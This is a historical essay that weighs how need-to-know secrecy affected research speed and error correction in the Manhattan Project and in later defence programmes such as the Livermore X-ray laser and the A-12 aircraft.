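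The barrier was therefore very effective against the people who were paying for the project. There was a good reason for it, since it spared Groves a public debate that would have revealed much to Germany and Japan. But it also left a handful of legislators to judge a two-billion-dollar programme on the word of the officials who ran it. Engel's visit suggests that the War Department could have trusted a few more legislators sooner.

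### The British

British officials and scientists had helped to start the work, but they were still subject to the need-to-know rule. When they arrived in late 1942, many thought compartmentalisation had already made efficient work impossible, and Groves was planning to extend it. The rule was also an effective excuse. An American who did not want to share a result could say his visitor did not need it, and the visitor could not tell whether the reason was security or national advantage.

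Britain and the United States negotiated for many months to settle the dispute. The Quebec Agreement of August 1943 restored the exchange of information, and British scientists then joined the American laboratories. The British mission to Los Alamos included Geoffrey Taylor and also Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

The Fuchs case is better evidence for thorough checks on individuals than for withholding results from their country. The original exclusion of the British might have kept Fuchs, the most damaging spy, out of the laboratory, but excluding an entire ally is a very blunt way to stop one person. Suspicion of Fuchs was not the reason the Americans had kept the British at a distance, and he was already reporting to the Soviets from Britain.

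### Secrecy against embarrassment

After the war, officials kept information from patients and the public. At the end of the Cold War, the government disclosed that researchers had carried out radiation experiments on people in the 1940s without their informed consent (Wilson, 2021, *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*). In 1994 President Clinton appointed the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments to investigate. It reported the next year that officials had kept some of this information secret to avoid embarrassment and lawsuits, even where national security did not require it. In 1947, for example, an Atomic Energy Commission official instructed that no document about human experiments be released if it might turn public opinion against the agency or lead to legal claims.

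The legal scholar Sudha Setty argues, in the discussion by Rindzevičiūtė and colleagues, that nuclear secrecy also covered up inefficiency and malfunctions at plants whose operation did serious harm to people and the environment.

These abuses involved secrecy towards outsiders more than barriers between scientists, but the need-to-know rule makes such abuses easier, because people cannot challenge a decision to withhold a document they don't know exists. The patients obviously needed to know what researchers had done to them, but under the rule only people who need information for their work on the project receive it.

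## What the barriers did to the speed of research

Groves believed that people worked faster when they kept to their own task, while Szilard told the Senate that barriers between scientists had delayed the bomb by eighteen months. Neither man measured the effect, and nobody can run the project again without its barriers. The best evidence from the project is a few episodes in which people learned something that a barrier had kept from them. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have since studied the choice between restricting and sharing information in simpler settings, and some of their results favour Groves.

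### Szilard's eighteen months

Szilard's figure of eighteen months does not quite follow from his own dates. According to the account Leviero reported, the Americans learned from Britain in mid-1941 what they should have seen about nine months earlier. The Associated Press quoted his best guess that the bomb could have been ready by "about the spring of 1944", some fifteen months before the first test in July 1945. He must have added other delays or rounded up to reach eighteen.

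Szilard (1944) wrote in *Proposed Conversation with Bush* that from the autumn of 1940 the rules prohibited a free exchange of views between related uranium groups. He and Fermi were studying fission at Columbia, where Harold Urey was studying uranium separation. Szilard and Fermi had made the relevant nuclear measurements, but had too little contact with Urey to realise that separated uranium-235 would make a small bomb.

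This explanation doesn't fit the timing well. Frisch and Peierls worked out in March 1940, months before the American rule took effect, that a bomber could carry a uranium-235 bomb. By then, American physicists had been free to discuss fission with one another for over a year without reaching the same conclusion. Frisch and Peierls had time for the problem partly because Britain barred them, as enemy aliens, from secret work on radar.

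Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, describes how American researchers went two years without considering a uranium-235 bomb that used fast neutrons. They were thinking of slow neutrons, which uranium-235 absorbs more readily, but a slow-neutron bomb would fizzle because heat would drive the uranium apart before the reaction could finish. The British pointed out both the problem and the solution. More contact with Urey might not have corrected the mistake, since it lay in nuclear physics, Szilard and Fermi's own subject. Still, if the two physicists had known that separation looked feasible, they would have had more reason to study pure uranium-235.

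Ord, relying largely on Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, blames the slow American start on a badly run committee with little money. Its chairman, Lyman Briggs, filed away the British report on the bomb without showing it to his scientists, and the physicist Mark Oliphant had to fly over from Britain to find out why nobody had replied. The United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the programme's last three years as in its first three. Briggs's behaviour could count as bad management or as secrecy, since scientists with no general right to see reports are unlikely to notice that one is missing. But a more energetic chairman could have passed the report on under the same rules.

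Szilard's memorandum also lists delays that had little to do with barriers between scientists. The government provided too little money until December 1941, the Chicago laboratory could not order its own materials, and the project lost four months on an engineering contractor that the scientists thought incapable of the job. Szilard considered the lack of discussion the worst problem, because it stopped scientists from forming a joint opinion that might have prevented such mistakes. But his forecasts were not always good. He gave the Hanford reactors and K-25, which both worked, hardly more than an even chance of working.

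A loss of several months in 1940 and 1941 is plausible. Szilard's dates support a loss of about nine months at most, and compartmentalisation probably accounts for only part of that.

### Liquid thermal diffusion

A better-documented delay involved a way of enriching uranium that the Navy developed and the Army's project ignored until 1944. Philip Abelson, who had co-written the neptunium paper of 1940, invented the method. His apparatus consisted of three vertical pipes, one inside another. Steam heated the innermost pipe, made of nickel, to about 280°C, while water kept the copper pipe around it at about 70°C. Liquid uranium hexafluoride filled the gap between them, which was about a quarter of a millimetre wide. Uranium-235 tended to collect near the hot wall and rise, so after a few days the liquid at the top of a 48-foot column was slightly enriched.

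The process was simple but extremely slow at producing highly enriched uranium. The government's uranium committee looked at it in 1940 and decided it was not worth pursuing, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. In mid-1941 Abelson moved to the Naval Research Laboratory, which wanted slightly enriched uranium for submarine reactors. Reviewers from the bomb project visited in January 1943 and calculated that a plant for bomb-grade uranium would need 600 days to reach steady production, so it would yield nothing before 1946. Groves objected to the amount of steam it would use. In a memoir passage reprinted in Isegoria's *The basic apparatus is a column* (2025), he puts the minimum cost at two billion dollars, about as much as the whole Manhattan Project.

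These objections applied to using thermal diffusion for the entire enrichment. It was much more promising as a first step, because the electromagnetic plant at Oak Ridge, Y-12, produced more when its raw material was already slightly enriched. Raising the share of uranium-235 from 0.71% to 0.89%, as the thermal plant eventually did, would let the same machines produce about a quarter more.

One of the reviewers, Eger Murphree, suggested in early 1943 that thermal diffusion could replace the lower stages of the gaseous diffusion plant, but the committee running the scientific work turned him down. People inside the project therefore had roughly the right idea more than a year before Groves acted on it, and ignorance of the Navy's work cannot explain the committee's refusal.

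Barriers did more harm after the decision, because they made it unlikely that anyone would reconsider it. Roosevelt had ordered that the Navy be excluded from the bomb programme, and OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion* says that Groves was not up to date on the Navy's progress by the spring of 1944. By then both Y-12 and K-25 were in serious trouble, so even a modest first step had become valuable. The Navy was just as poorly informed about the Army's work. In January 1943 Abelson's superior, Ross Gunn, asked Bush for information on reactors, unaware that the Chicago reactor had started the month before, and Bush refused.

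Philip Abelson got around the barriers through friends. In *Philip Abelson's Interview (1966)*, published by the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, he told Groueff that secrecy limited his contact with the Columbia group working on gaseous diffusion. But he had "a fairly good intelligence system" and knew the group was having difficulties. When he heard that someone was travelling to a laboratory in the West whose name he did not know, he made sure the traveller took a copy of his report. Teller read it and told Oppenheimer, who told Groves.

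Abelson told the story differently thirty-six years later, in the museum's *Philip Abelson's Interview (2002)*. In this version, someone told him to take a summary of his work to the balcony of the Warner Theatre at eight o'clock one evening and wait for a man who would identify himself. The man was William Parsons, a naval officer who headed the Ordnance Division at Los Alamos, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Both stories may describe the same delivery, with Parsons carrying the report that Teller read.

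Official channels worked quickly once Oppenheimer knew what to ask for. He requested the Navy's reports from Conant on 4 March 1944, and Conant forwarded them. On 28 April he told Groves that thermal diffusion could raise Y-12's production by 30 to 40 per cent many months before K-25 was due to start. Groves appointed reviewers at the end of May and approved a plant on 24 June. Its 2,142 columns were copied from the Navy's design. Part of the plant was running by mid-September, but leaks delayed production and the whole plant did not operate until March 1945.

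The usual estimate is that the thermal diffusion plant brought the uranium bomb forward by about a week. The project gained that week despite adopting the process late, so the estimate doesn't show how much time the delay lost. Groves wrote in his memoir that if he had appreciated the possibilities of thermal diffusion, he would have started much sooner and built a bigger plant. He thought the effect on production in June and July 1945 "would have been appreciable".

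Y-12's output gives a rough upper limit on the time lost. With a quarter more output, the plant would have made a given amount of uranium-235 in four-fifths of the time, saving about ten weeks over a year of steady production. The real saving would probably have been smaller, because Y-12's output rose steeply near the end of the war. The thermal plant also took its steam from K-25's powerhouse, which was not yet available in early 1943. The delay therefore probably set the project back by weeks. Compartmentalisation was one cause, along with a presidential order, rivalry between the services and a committee's rejection of a good suggestion.

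Groves himself had information from both sides of the barrier. He had visited Abelson's laboratory in September 1942, and he knew about the trouble at both Oak Ridge plants. But he lacked someone to tell him that Abelson's work was now relevant to that trouble, and his own rules had left few people able to do so.

Abelson said in 2002 that the policy was partly meant to prevent "a lot of crosstalk", and that he knew what he wanted to do and had no time for chitchat. He did not complain that isolation had slowed his own research. His account is good evidence for Groves's view of how people work, especially since the project had neglected his results. But a barrier that protects an inventor from interruptions can also keep his invention from the people who need it.

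### The computing group at Los Alamos

The computing group offers something closer to a before-and-after comparison. It used IBM punched-card machines to simulate the implosion bomb. Each problem was a deck of cards that operators passed repeatedly through a series of machines as the calculation moved forward in time. Secrecy prevented IBM from sending a crew to install the machines, according to *Trinity by the Numbers* (2021), so Feynman and two colleagues began assembling them. The delay was short because a former IBM technician whom the Army had drafted arrived three days after the machines.

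Many of the operators were young soldiers with technical ability. Feynman recalls in *Los Alamos From Below* that the Army had told them nothing, so they were punching numbers they did not understand, and they had completed three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then obtained permission for Feynman to explain the work. The operators were excited, worked at night without supervision and began inventing better methods. They completed nine problems in three months, a ninefold increase in their rate, and in Feynman's view "all that had to be done was to tell them what it was".

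Archer (2021), in *The Los Alamos Computing Facility during the Manhattan Project*, gives similar figures of less than one problem a month before the talk and twelve between April and July 1945. But other things had changed too. Faster multiplying machines, some of which could also divide, came into use in November 1944. In January 1945 Feynman took over from Stanley Frankel, who by Feynman's account had stopped supervising anyone because he was busy making a machine print tables of arctangents. The group also began to run up to three problems at once, using cards of a different colour for each, so that machines no longer stood idle. Archer calls this "a major part of the speedup".

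Running problems in parallel could by itself explain a threefold increase. If the group always had three problems in progress and finished three a month, each problem took about a month, down from three months. The talk, the new supervisor, the better machines and ordinary practice would then together have to account for the remaining threefold gain.

The dates give Feynman some support. Archer thinks Feynman probably gave the talk in March 1945. The group completed nothing that month, although it had had the new machines since November and the new supervisor since January. The parallel running may also have been partly a result of the talk, because Archer describes it as one of the improvements the operators found after they learned what they were working on. If so, treating it as a rival explanation would understate the talk's effect.

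The operators made another improvement during an urgent calculation while Feynman was away. Until then, they had gone back and repeated the work whenever a machine made an error. They noticed that a wrong card at first affected only the numbers near it, and that the error spread a little further in each cycle. People can notice such a pattern without knowing that they are simulating a bomb, but they are more likely to look for it if they know what the numbers mean and why the answer is urgent.

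Groves could also have cited this group as an example of the distraction he worried about. Frankel had designed the whole system and understood its purpose, and his curiosity about the machines nearly stopped the work. However, keeping the operators ignorant had done nothing to prevent this, and the laboratory dealt with it by replacing him as supervisor.

Telling the operators also added fairly little security risk. Archer names 21 of them and considers his list probably incomplete. If each had the 0.2% chance of leaking assumed for the imaginary project of 1,000 people, there was about a 4% chance that at least one would leak. They could have revealed the laboratory's purpose and something about the calculations, but much less than a physicist such as Fuchs could.

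Feynman also describes how, before Los Alamos was ready, his research group at Princeton sent him to Chicago, where he went from team to team asking people to explain their problems. One team had been stuck for three months. Feynman suggested another approach, and the man explaining the problem solved it in half an hour. Polanyi had this kind of useful surprise in mind, though people rarely tell stories about visits that didn't help.

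### Experiments on early sharing

Systematic studies avoid some of the problems with anecdotes, although none of these comes from inside a secret weapons project. In *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019), the economist Daniel Gross examined the secrecy orders that the US Patent Office issued on about 11,000 patent applications during the Second World War, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. The orders stopped inventors from disclosing their work, and the office lifted nearly all of them when the war ended. Gross found that the orders seem to have kept the technology out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on it. His evidence concerns secrecy towards outsiders, and it applies to compartments only to the extent that a laboratory cut off from its neighbour is in the same position as an outside inventor.

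Kevin Boudreau and Karim Lakhani tested the timing of disclosure in a field experiment, which they published in 2015 as *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. They divided 733 people into matched groups and gave them a computing problem from biology. In one arrangement, participants could see and reuse each other's solutions during the contest. In another, solutions stayed secret until the end.

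Early disclosure reduced participation and effort but led to better solutions on average, because people concentrated on the approaches that were already working. Under secrecy, participants tried a wider range of approaches. Groves was therefore partly right that barriers can make people work harder. But these participants were competing with each other, and a contestant who expects rivals to copy an idea has less reason to work on it. Salaried colleagues have less to fear from copying. The result favours early sharing when a project needs a good answer soon, although sharing can narrow the search.

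Removing a barrier may not be enough to bring scattered facts together. The psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (1985). They asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every member had all the information, 83% of the groups chose the candidate the full set of facts favoured. In other groups, the experimenters distributed the same facts so that each member's share made a weaker candidate look better. Although the members could talk freely, only 18% of those groups chose the best candidate.

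In meetings, people mostly discuss what they all already know. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod combined 65 studies of this problem in *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (2012). They found that groups with scattered information were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had everything. One joint meeting is therefore unlikely to make up for months of separation. The effect is probably smaller in a real laboratory, because the experimenters deliberately arranged the facts to mislead each member. Most divisions of labour do not mislead people this way, and physicists who know their colleagues' specialities can ask them direct questions.

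### When less communication helps

The wider search that Boudreau and Lakhani saw under secrecy matters most when the popular approach is wrong. The philosopher Kevin Zollman modelled this problem, beginning with *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). In these models, scientists choose between an old method with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They favour whichever looks better on the evidence they have seen. If everyone sees unlucky early results for the new method, everyone may drop it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake. Zollman found that communities with fewer links between members were more likely to settle on the right method, but took longer to do so.

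For example, suppose that the old method works half the time. The new one works either 60% or 40% of the time, and three laboratories consider both equally likely. The true rate is 60%. Each laboratory tries the new method five times and keeps it only if successes outnumber failures in the results it has seen.

A laboratory working alone gives up on the better method if it sees two or fewer successes in its five trials, which happens about 32% of the time. The chance that all three laboratories independently give up is 0.32<sup>3</sup>, or about 3%. If they pool their fifteen trials, they all reach the same decision, and they give up if they see seven or fewer successes, which happens about 21% of the time. Pooling makes each laboratory more likely to be right, but it also makes it about seven times more likely that nobody continues with the better method.

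| Trials per laboratory | Sharing: all three give up | Working alone: a given laboratory gives up | Working alone: all three give up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 21% | 32% | 3% |
| 50 | 0.8% | 10% | 0.1% |

The second row illustrates the reply by Sarita Rosenstock, Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor, *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017). They explored a wider range of cases and found that limiting communication helped only when the problem was hard to learn about, because the methods differed little, there were few researchers, or each collected little data. With fifty trials per laboratory, the laboratories are unlikely to all abandon the better method even if they share everything, while a laboratory working alone still has a 10% chance of choosing the worse one. The laboratories in the example must also share their results eventually, or those that gave up on the better method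 will never find out that they were wrong.

Centrifuges for enriching uranium may be a real case of settling too early. Ord reports that the American and Soviet wartime teams committed too quickly to one basic design and then tried only minor changes to it. The project abandoned centrifuges, but after the war small teams made them work with existing engineering techniques, and they became about fifty times more efficient than other methods. In 1944 Szilard had predicted that better ways of separating uranium would appear if more scientists had the basic facts, and the centrifuge's later success suggests that a better way did exist.

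However, it does not support using compartments to preserve a variety of approaches, because the American team worked under compartment rules and still settled on a poor design. A manager who wants variety can fund several approaches and still let the teams talk, as long as they do not all have to follow the majority. The Manhattan Project funded several enrichment methods at once, which gave it some protection against a wrong choice regardless of how much its scientists shared.

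In *Secret Innovation*, Joseph and Poznansky (2024) defend internal secrecy on different grounds. They accept that openness generally encourages innovation, but argue that secrecy can protect a risky idea from being rejected before anyone has tested it. In their model, a researcher wants to run a pilot study, and her manager decides whether to put the result into use. Each step has adverse political consequences for both of them, such as blame for waste or an accident, but these fall mostly on whoever authorises the step.

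Suppose, with invented numbers, that authorising the pilot costs 2 units and authorising its use costs 6, and that the other person bears a quarter of each cost. If the pilot succeeds, the project will be worth 10 units to each of them, and both put the chance of that at 30%. A manager who must approve the pilot openly expects a net value of 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 2 = −0.8 units, so he refuses.

If the researcher can run the pilot in secret, she bears the 2 herself but will bear only 1.5 of the later cost. She expects 0.3 × (10 − 1.5) − 2 = 0.55 and goes ahead. The manager bears only 0.5 of the cost of the pilot and expects 0.3 × (10 − 6) − 0.5 = 0.7. Both expect to gain from a study he would have forbidden, even though they want the same things. He may prefer not to check on her even when checking is free, because if he found out about the study he would have to stop it.

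Under the model, secret organisations reject more of their ideas after testing, but also produce some radical successes that an open agency would never have attempted. Joseph and Poznansky illustrate this with the CORONA reconnaissance satellite and with MKULTRA, the CIA's attempt to develop mind control, whose later exposure led to reforms of American intelligence. Because these two cases were chosen to illustrate the theory, they cannot show how often secrecy leads to such successes or abuses. Secret testing also requires researchers who do not mind the moral and political harm of a pilot project but will report its results honestly, which is an unusual combination.

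The model leaves out what researchers might have learned from colleagues, so it cannot show whether secrecy helps on balance. It also concerns secrecy towards managers, whereas Groves's rules mainly kept information from fellow researchers and concentrated it at the top. Szilard's memorandum describes a wartime case that resembles the model. In September 1942 the Chicago laboratory received a directive not to develop cooling systems that could not yield usable material by the spring of 1944. Scientists disobeyed it, and Wigner continued to design a water-cooled reactor with the help of one engineer. Early in 1943 the contractor DuPont chose water cooling for the plant it was to build. Wigner's design needed protection from the people issuing directives, and keeping it from chemists and physicists at the other sites would not have made it safer.

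## What the barriers did to the correction of errors

The Manhattan Project could often make up for lost time by spending more money, but an uncorrected error can kill people or ruin a whole programme. Critics of compartmentalisation argue that barriers make such errors more likely to persist.

Blaming compartments for a particular error requires evidence that someone inside the project had the correct information and that a rule kept them from the people making the mistake. If only outsiders had the information, external secrecy is the likelier cause. Sometimes nobody had it. In other cases, the right official heard a warning and ignored it, so looser access rules might have changed nothing.

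### Water and uranium at Oak Ridge

A chain reaction can start by accident in enriched uranium. Each fission releases two or three neutrons, and the reaction keeps going only if enough of them split other nuclei before they escape or something else absorbs them. A larger lump loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so the reaction sustains itself once the lump reaches a critical mass.

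Water lowers that mass because it slows neutrons. A neutron leaves a fission at about 20,000 kilometres a second, and once slowed it is roughly 500 times as likely to split a uranium-235 nucleus it meets. Hydrogen nuclei weigh almost the same as neutrons, so a neutron loses on average half its energy each time it hits one, and about eighteen collisions are enough to slow it fully. Water around the uranium also reflects some escaping neutrons back into it.

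| Highly enriched uranium | Approximate critical mass of uranium-235 |
|---|---|
| Solid metal sphere in air | 50 kg |
| Solid metal sphere surrounded by water | 23 kg |
| Dissolved in water at the most dangerous concentration, surrounded by water | 0.8 kg |

These are rounded modern values, and less enriched uranium needs more. A plant could therefore have far too little uranium for a bomb but enough in one tank to kill the people beside it.

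According to Feynman, the staff handling uranium solutions at Oak Ridge during the war did not know this. They were producing their first tiny amounts of enriched uranium and kept mismeasuring how much uranium-235 a sample contained. Los Alamos sent instructions, which did not help. Emilio Segrè, a physicist there, said he would have to go and look. The Army at first refused to let him, because its policy was to keep all the information from Los Alamos in one place.

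Segrè insisted and eventually went to the plant, where he saw workers wheeling a large container of green uranium nitrate solution. He asked whether they would handle it the same way once the uranium was purified, and they said they would. They were astonished when he asked whether it wouldn't explode. According to Feynman, the Army took this as proof that it should never have let any information in, because now everybody was upset.

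Army officers had considered the danger only for uranium metal. They knew that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms and were confident that the plant would never contain that much purified uranium. Feynman says that in water "less than a tenth - no, a hundredth" of that amount would be enough. The modern figure for a solution is about one twenty-fifth of 20 kilograms, which lies between his two guesses.

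Existing knowledge was enough to recognise the danger. Before journals stopped printing such work, physicists had published the finding that slow neutrons are especially effective at splitting uranium-235. A few miles from the separation plants, the pilot reactor at X-10 ran on neutrons slowed by graphite. But most of the people handling the solutions did not know that their product was meant for a chain reaction, so they had no reason to look up what slow neutrons do to it.

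Oppenheimer telegraphed Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. At Los Alamos, Robert Christy's group calculated safe amounts for solutions, and Feynman's did the same for dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge, but he caught pneumonia and Feynman went instead. Feynman found the plant in a worse state than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed large lots of boxes in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the wall, and neutrons could pass through it.

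The remedies were fairly simple. Workers could add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions, and could keep the boxes further apart. The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give these rules without explaining how neutrons behave. Feynman answered that people could not obey rules unless they understood how it all worked. He then used a sentence Oppenheimer had given him, saying that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the plant's staff were fully informed. The colonel thought about it for five minutes and agreed to let him explain.

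The boxes behind the wall help to explain Feynman's refusal. A storekeeper who has only a rule for spacing boxes in a room doesn't know what to do about the room next door, but someone who knows that neutrons go through walls can work it out.

After Feynman's talk, the plant's engineers set up groups to make their own calculations and began redesigning the equipment. Some months later two of them showed him the blueprints of a new plant, designed so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. Feynman did not know what one of the symbols meant and was too embarrassed to ask, so he pointed to an example and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, expecting them to say that it was a window. They traced the pipes through the drawings and found that he had pointed to a real flaw. The engineers understood the piping far better than he did, and they could recognise the flaw because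 they now knew what the valves were supposed to prevent.

Feynman told this story some thirty years later, partly for laughs. The conversation with the colonel is hard to check, though Groves's restrictions on what Los Alamos and Oak Ridge could discuss make the Army's attitude believable. Feynman exaggerates when he says that the plant "would have blown up". A solution that goes critical heats up and forms bubbles, which usually interrupts the reaction before it can cause a large explosion, but the burst of radiation can be deadly. A chain reaction of this kind irradiated eight workers at Y-12 in June 1958, after enriched uranium solution leaked into a drum and water followed it in.

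People who knew exactly what a critical mass was still had accidents at Los Alamos. *Lessons Learned From Early Criticality Accidents* (Malenfant, 1996) describes four between July 1945 and May 1946. In two of them, a block of enriched uranium falling through a ring of uranium hydride set off a larger burst than the experimenters had intended. In August 1945, a researcher working without a scientific colleague received a fatal dose while stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium sphere.

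The laboratory then banned solo work on hazardous experiments. Others were therefore present on 21 May 1946 when Louis Slotin demonstrated how to assemble a plutonium core inside a beryllium shell, which he had offered to do "in about two minutes". The shell closed too far. Slotin died nine days later, and the accident exposed seven other people to radiation. Malenfant concluded that familiarity had apparently led to contempt for the hazard and that managers had been negligent. He wanted independent review and written plans, but warned against replacing good practice with rules that become an end in themselves. Feynman was right that rules fail easily when people don't know the reasons for them, but Slotin knew the reasons and still needed rules.

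Internal secrecy was the main cause of the danger at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had knowledge that Oak Ridge needed, but a deliberate policy stopped it from sharing that knowledge. Chance also played a large part in averting the danger, because Segrè had gone to Oak Ridge for another reason, to sort out the assays.

### The X-ray laser at Livermore

In the 1980s Livermore tried to develop an X-ray laser, a weapon that would turn part of the energy of a nuclear explosion into a beam to destroy missiles or satellites at long range. The work was part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme. Scientists disagreed about how bright the laser had been in underground tests and about what the laboratory had told officials it could become.

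Brightness is a beam's power divided by the solid angle over which it spreads. Halving the beam's angular width at the same power makes it four times as bright. A power reading that is 50% too high makes the calculated brightness 50% too high. The power was difficult to measure because the pulse was so intense that it interacted with the measuring device.

Livermore's own scientists found the problem when they analysed their data, and they changed some of the equipment, according to *SDI Program* (1986), a review by the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's investigative agency. The laboratory had briefed the missile-defence office on its results in June 1985, and did so again in July with revised data. That November, the Los Angeles Times reported that scientists from Livermore, Los Alamos and the JASON group of advisers had all found serious technical problems. GAO interviewed the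 critics named by the newspaper and found that they were participants in the programme or peer reviewers, and that they generally supported it but wanted certain problems solved.

Classified criticism therefore seems to have worked reasonably well on the measurements. But Congress's auditors investigated only after two representatives had asked questions, many of them prompted by press reports. The auditors concluded that the instruments had no "design flaw" but said they could not explain why in an unclassified document, so readers without a clearance could not check their reasoning.

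Correcting what officials had been told was much harder. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's nuclear design work and later all its defence work, thought that Edward Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood were overselling the laser. In December 1983 Teller wrote to George Keyworth, the President's science adviser, that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions and that the laser was ready for engineering. Woodruff drafted a reply in which he changed "quantitative" to "qualitative", a weaker claim of agreement, and wrote that the laser was not ready for engineering. The laboratory's director, Roger Batzel, preferred that he not send it, so he did not.

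A year later Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, the chief arms negotiator, about a far brighter design called Super-Excalibur. A single device "the size of an executive desk", he wrote, could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force. Super-Excalibur was still mainly theoretical, and nobody had tried it in a nuclear test. Woodruff drafted another correction, calling such a weapon "Not impossible, but very unlikely". Batzel again preferred that he not send it. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985 and later filed a grievance with the University of California, which ran the laboratory.

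GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) complicates Woodruff's account. Batzel said he stopped the letters because Keyworth was a physicist who knew Teller as a "technical optimist", and because the letter to Nitze discussed budgets, which were supposed to go through the Department of Energy. Woodruff did give both men his views in person, and spent about two hours with Nitze. He had also made some optimistic statements himself, including a January 1984 memorandum that described two of Teller's three factors as being in "excellent quantitative agreement with predictions". But he told the auditors that he never had a chance to give his views to Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, who had received a similar letter from Teller. He also could not get a meeting with William Casey, the director of the CIA, whom Wood had briefed in April 1985 using test results that Livermore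 later found to be incorrect.

GAO's main finding was that Livermore's official statements resembled most of the claims Woodruff objected to. This supports Teller less than it may seem to, because the auditors did not check whether the official statements were correct, and both the statements and the claims could have been too optimistic. The scientists the auditors consulted disagreed about the accuracy of the claims. In 1989 Representative Pete Stark demanded that the auditors withdraw the report as inaccurate and biased, and they refused, according to The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989).

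Need-to-know rules had little to do with this, since Woodruff had the clearance, the data and a senior post. His letters were stopped because his director preferred not to send them. External secrecy made that preference matter more. A scientist who thinks a colleague has exaggerated an unclassified result can publish a reply that anyone may read, including officials he has never met, whereas Woodruff had to persuade a handful of officials in separate meetings. He left no written material with Nitze. George Dacey, who investigated for the Department of Energy, thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but conceded that fuller documentation of Woodruff's views would have left a more complete record.

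### The Navy's A-12

The A-12 was a carrier-based attack aircraft meant to be hard to detect on radar, and it was a special access programme from the start. In January 1988 the Navy gave McDonnell Douglas and General Dynamics a contract to develop it, with a ceiling price of $4.777 billion. The companies would have to pay any costs above that, and the first flight was due in June 1990. By January 1991 the aircraft was 8,000 pounds overweight and at least $1 billion over budget, and the Secretary of Defense, Dick Cheney, refused to rescue it. The Pentagon had spent about $3 billion on the programme by then, according to GAO (1991).

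Cheney was particularly angry that he had assured Congress in April 1990 that the programme was going well. Five weeks later the companies told the Navy that the first flight would be late, that they could not cover the cost overrun and that the aircraft would not meet some of its specifications. Chester Paul Beach, a senior Navy lawyer, led an inquiry into why nobody had warned Cheney properly, and reported in November.

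Many people had foreseen the problems. According to the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Review of the A-12 Aircraft Program* (1991), Beach's main conclusion was that the existing controls could have revealed them if people had operated those controls properly. In March and July 1989, a Navy analyst gave the programme manager, Captain Lawrence Elberfeld, estimates as high as $200 million over the ceiling. Elberfeld used a lower figure in his reports, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the A-12 Went Down* (1991). That October, a draft from the Pentagon comptroller's office projected a $500 million overrun and a one-year delay. The office withdrew the draft after the Secretary of the Navy and John Betti, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, disagreed with it.

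Access limits mattered most for Gary Christle's office, which normally reviewed cost data from large defence contracts. Abba, one of Christle's analysts, recalls in *The A-12 Cost Overrun* (2026) that secrecy had kept the office from reviewing the A-12. The Pentagon already had the figures, because the contractors sent monthly cost reports to the Navy, which forwarded them every quarter. Betti's deputy arranged access on 26 March 1990. Within a day or two, Christle had compared the figures with those from earlier aircraft at the same stage and concluded that the contract would run at least $1 billion over its ceiling and at least a year late.

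Betti did not pass Christle's warning on to Cheney as a serious one. He considered Christle very knowledgeable but called him a "new kid on the block" on the A-12. Christle was new to the programme because the access rules had kept him out of it. The rules therefore delayed his warning and then gave Betti a reason to discount it. Betti relied instead on assurances from the Navy and the two companies. The Inspector General criticised Betti for failing to make them show where Christle had gone wrong, and Betti resigned in December 1990.

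Secrecy also got in the way of routine checks. Aviation Week (1990) reported that Navy headquarters did not receive the usual performance report on the A-12 because the computer program that prepared it ran at a site without clearance. In January 1990 Pentagon cost reviewers had to give General Dynamics the notes they had taken there so that the company could check them for classified information. The company lost one set, then decided that the notes had contained nothing classified. The Department of Defense Inspector General objected to any procedure that gave a contractor control over its overseers' notes.

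The companies were competing on another fighter, and a Pentagon analyst told the magazine that they would not share technologies that could have helped the A-12. Giving more auditors access to the programme's files would not have removed this barrier between the companies.

Other failures had nothing to do with access. In May 1990 the companies told Elberfeld that they would very likely exceed the ceiling. He proposed a frank briefing for the Navy's acquisition chief, but Rear Admiral John Calvert did not want to report a problem without a solution. The two men went to a meeting about buying the first six production aircraft and did not mention the likely overrun. The Navy ordered the six aircraft on 31 May for $1.198 billion, and the companies formally admitted the overrun the next day.

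Poor management was therefore the main cause, and internal secrecy contributed. The comptroller's staff knew enough to raise the alarm in October 1989, but their superiors overruled them. Abba also notes that overruns recurred across defence programmes and often came to light too late to react. Still, if Christle's office had seen the reports routinely, Betti would have heard the warning earlier, and from someone he could not dismiss as new. Other secret programmes also had problems with access. GAO's *Special Access Programs* (1989) found that some of the bodies meant to monitor special access programmes had trouble getting access in time.

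### Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers at Los Alamos expected it to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT, but it released the energy of fifteen million, making it the largest explosion the country has ever set off. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited atolls to the east and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon No. 5*. One crew member died that September.

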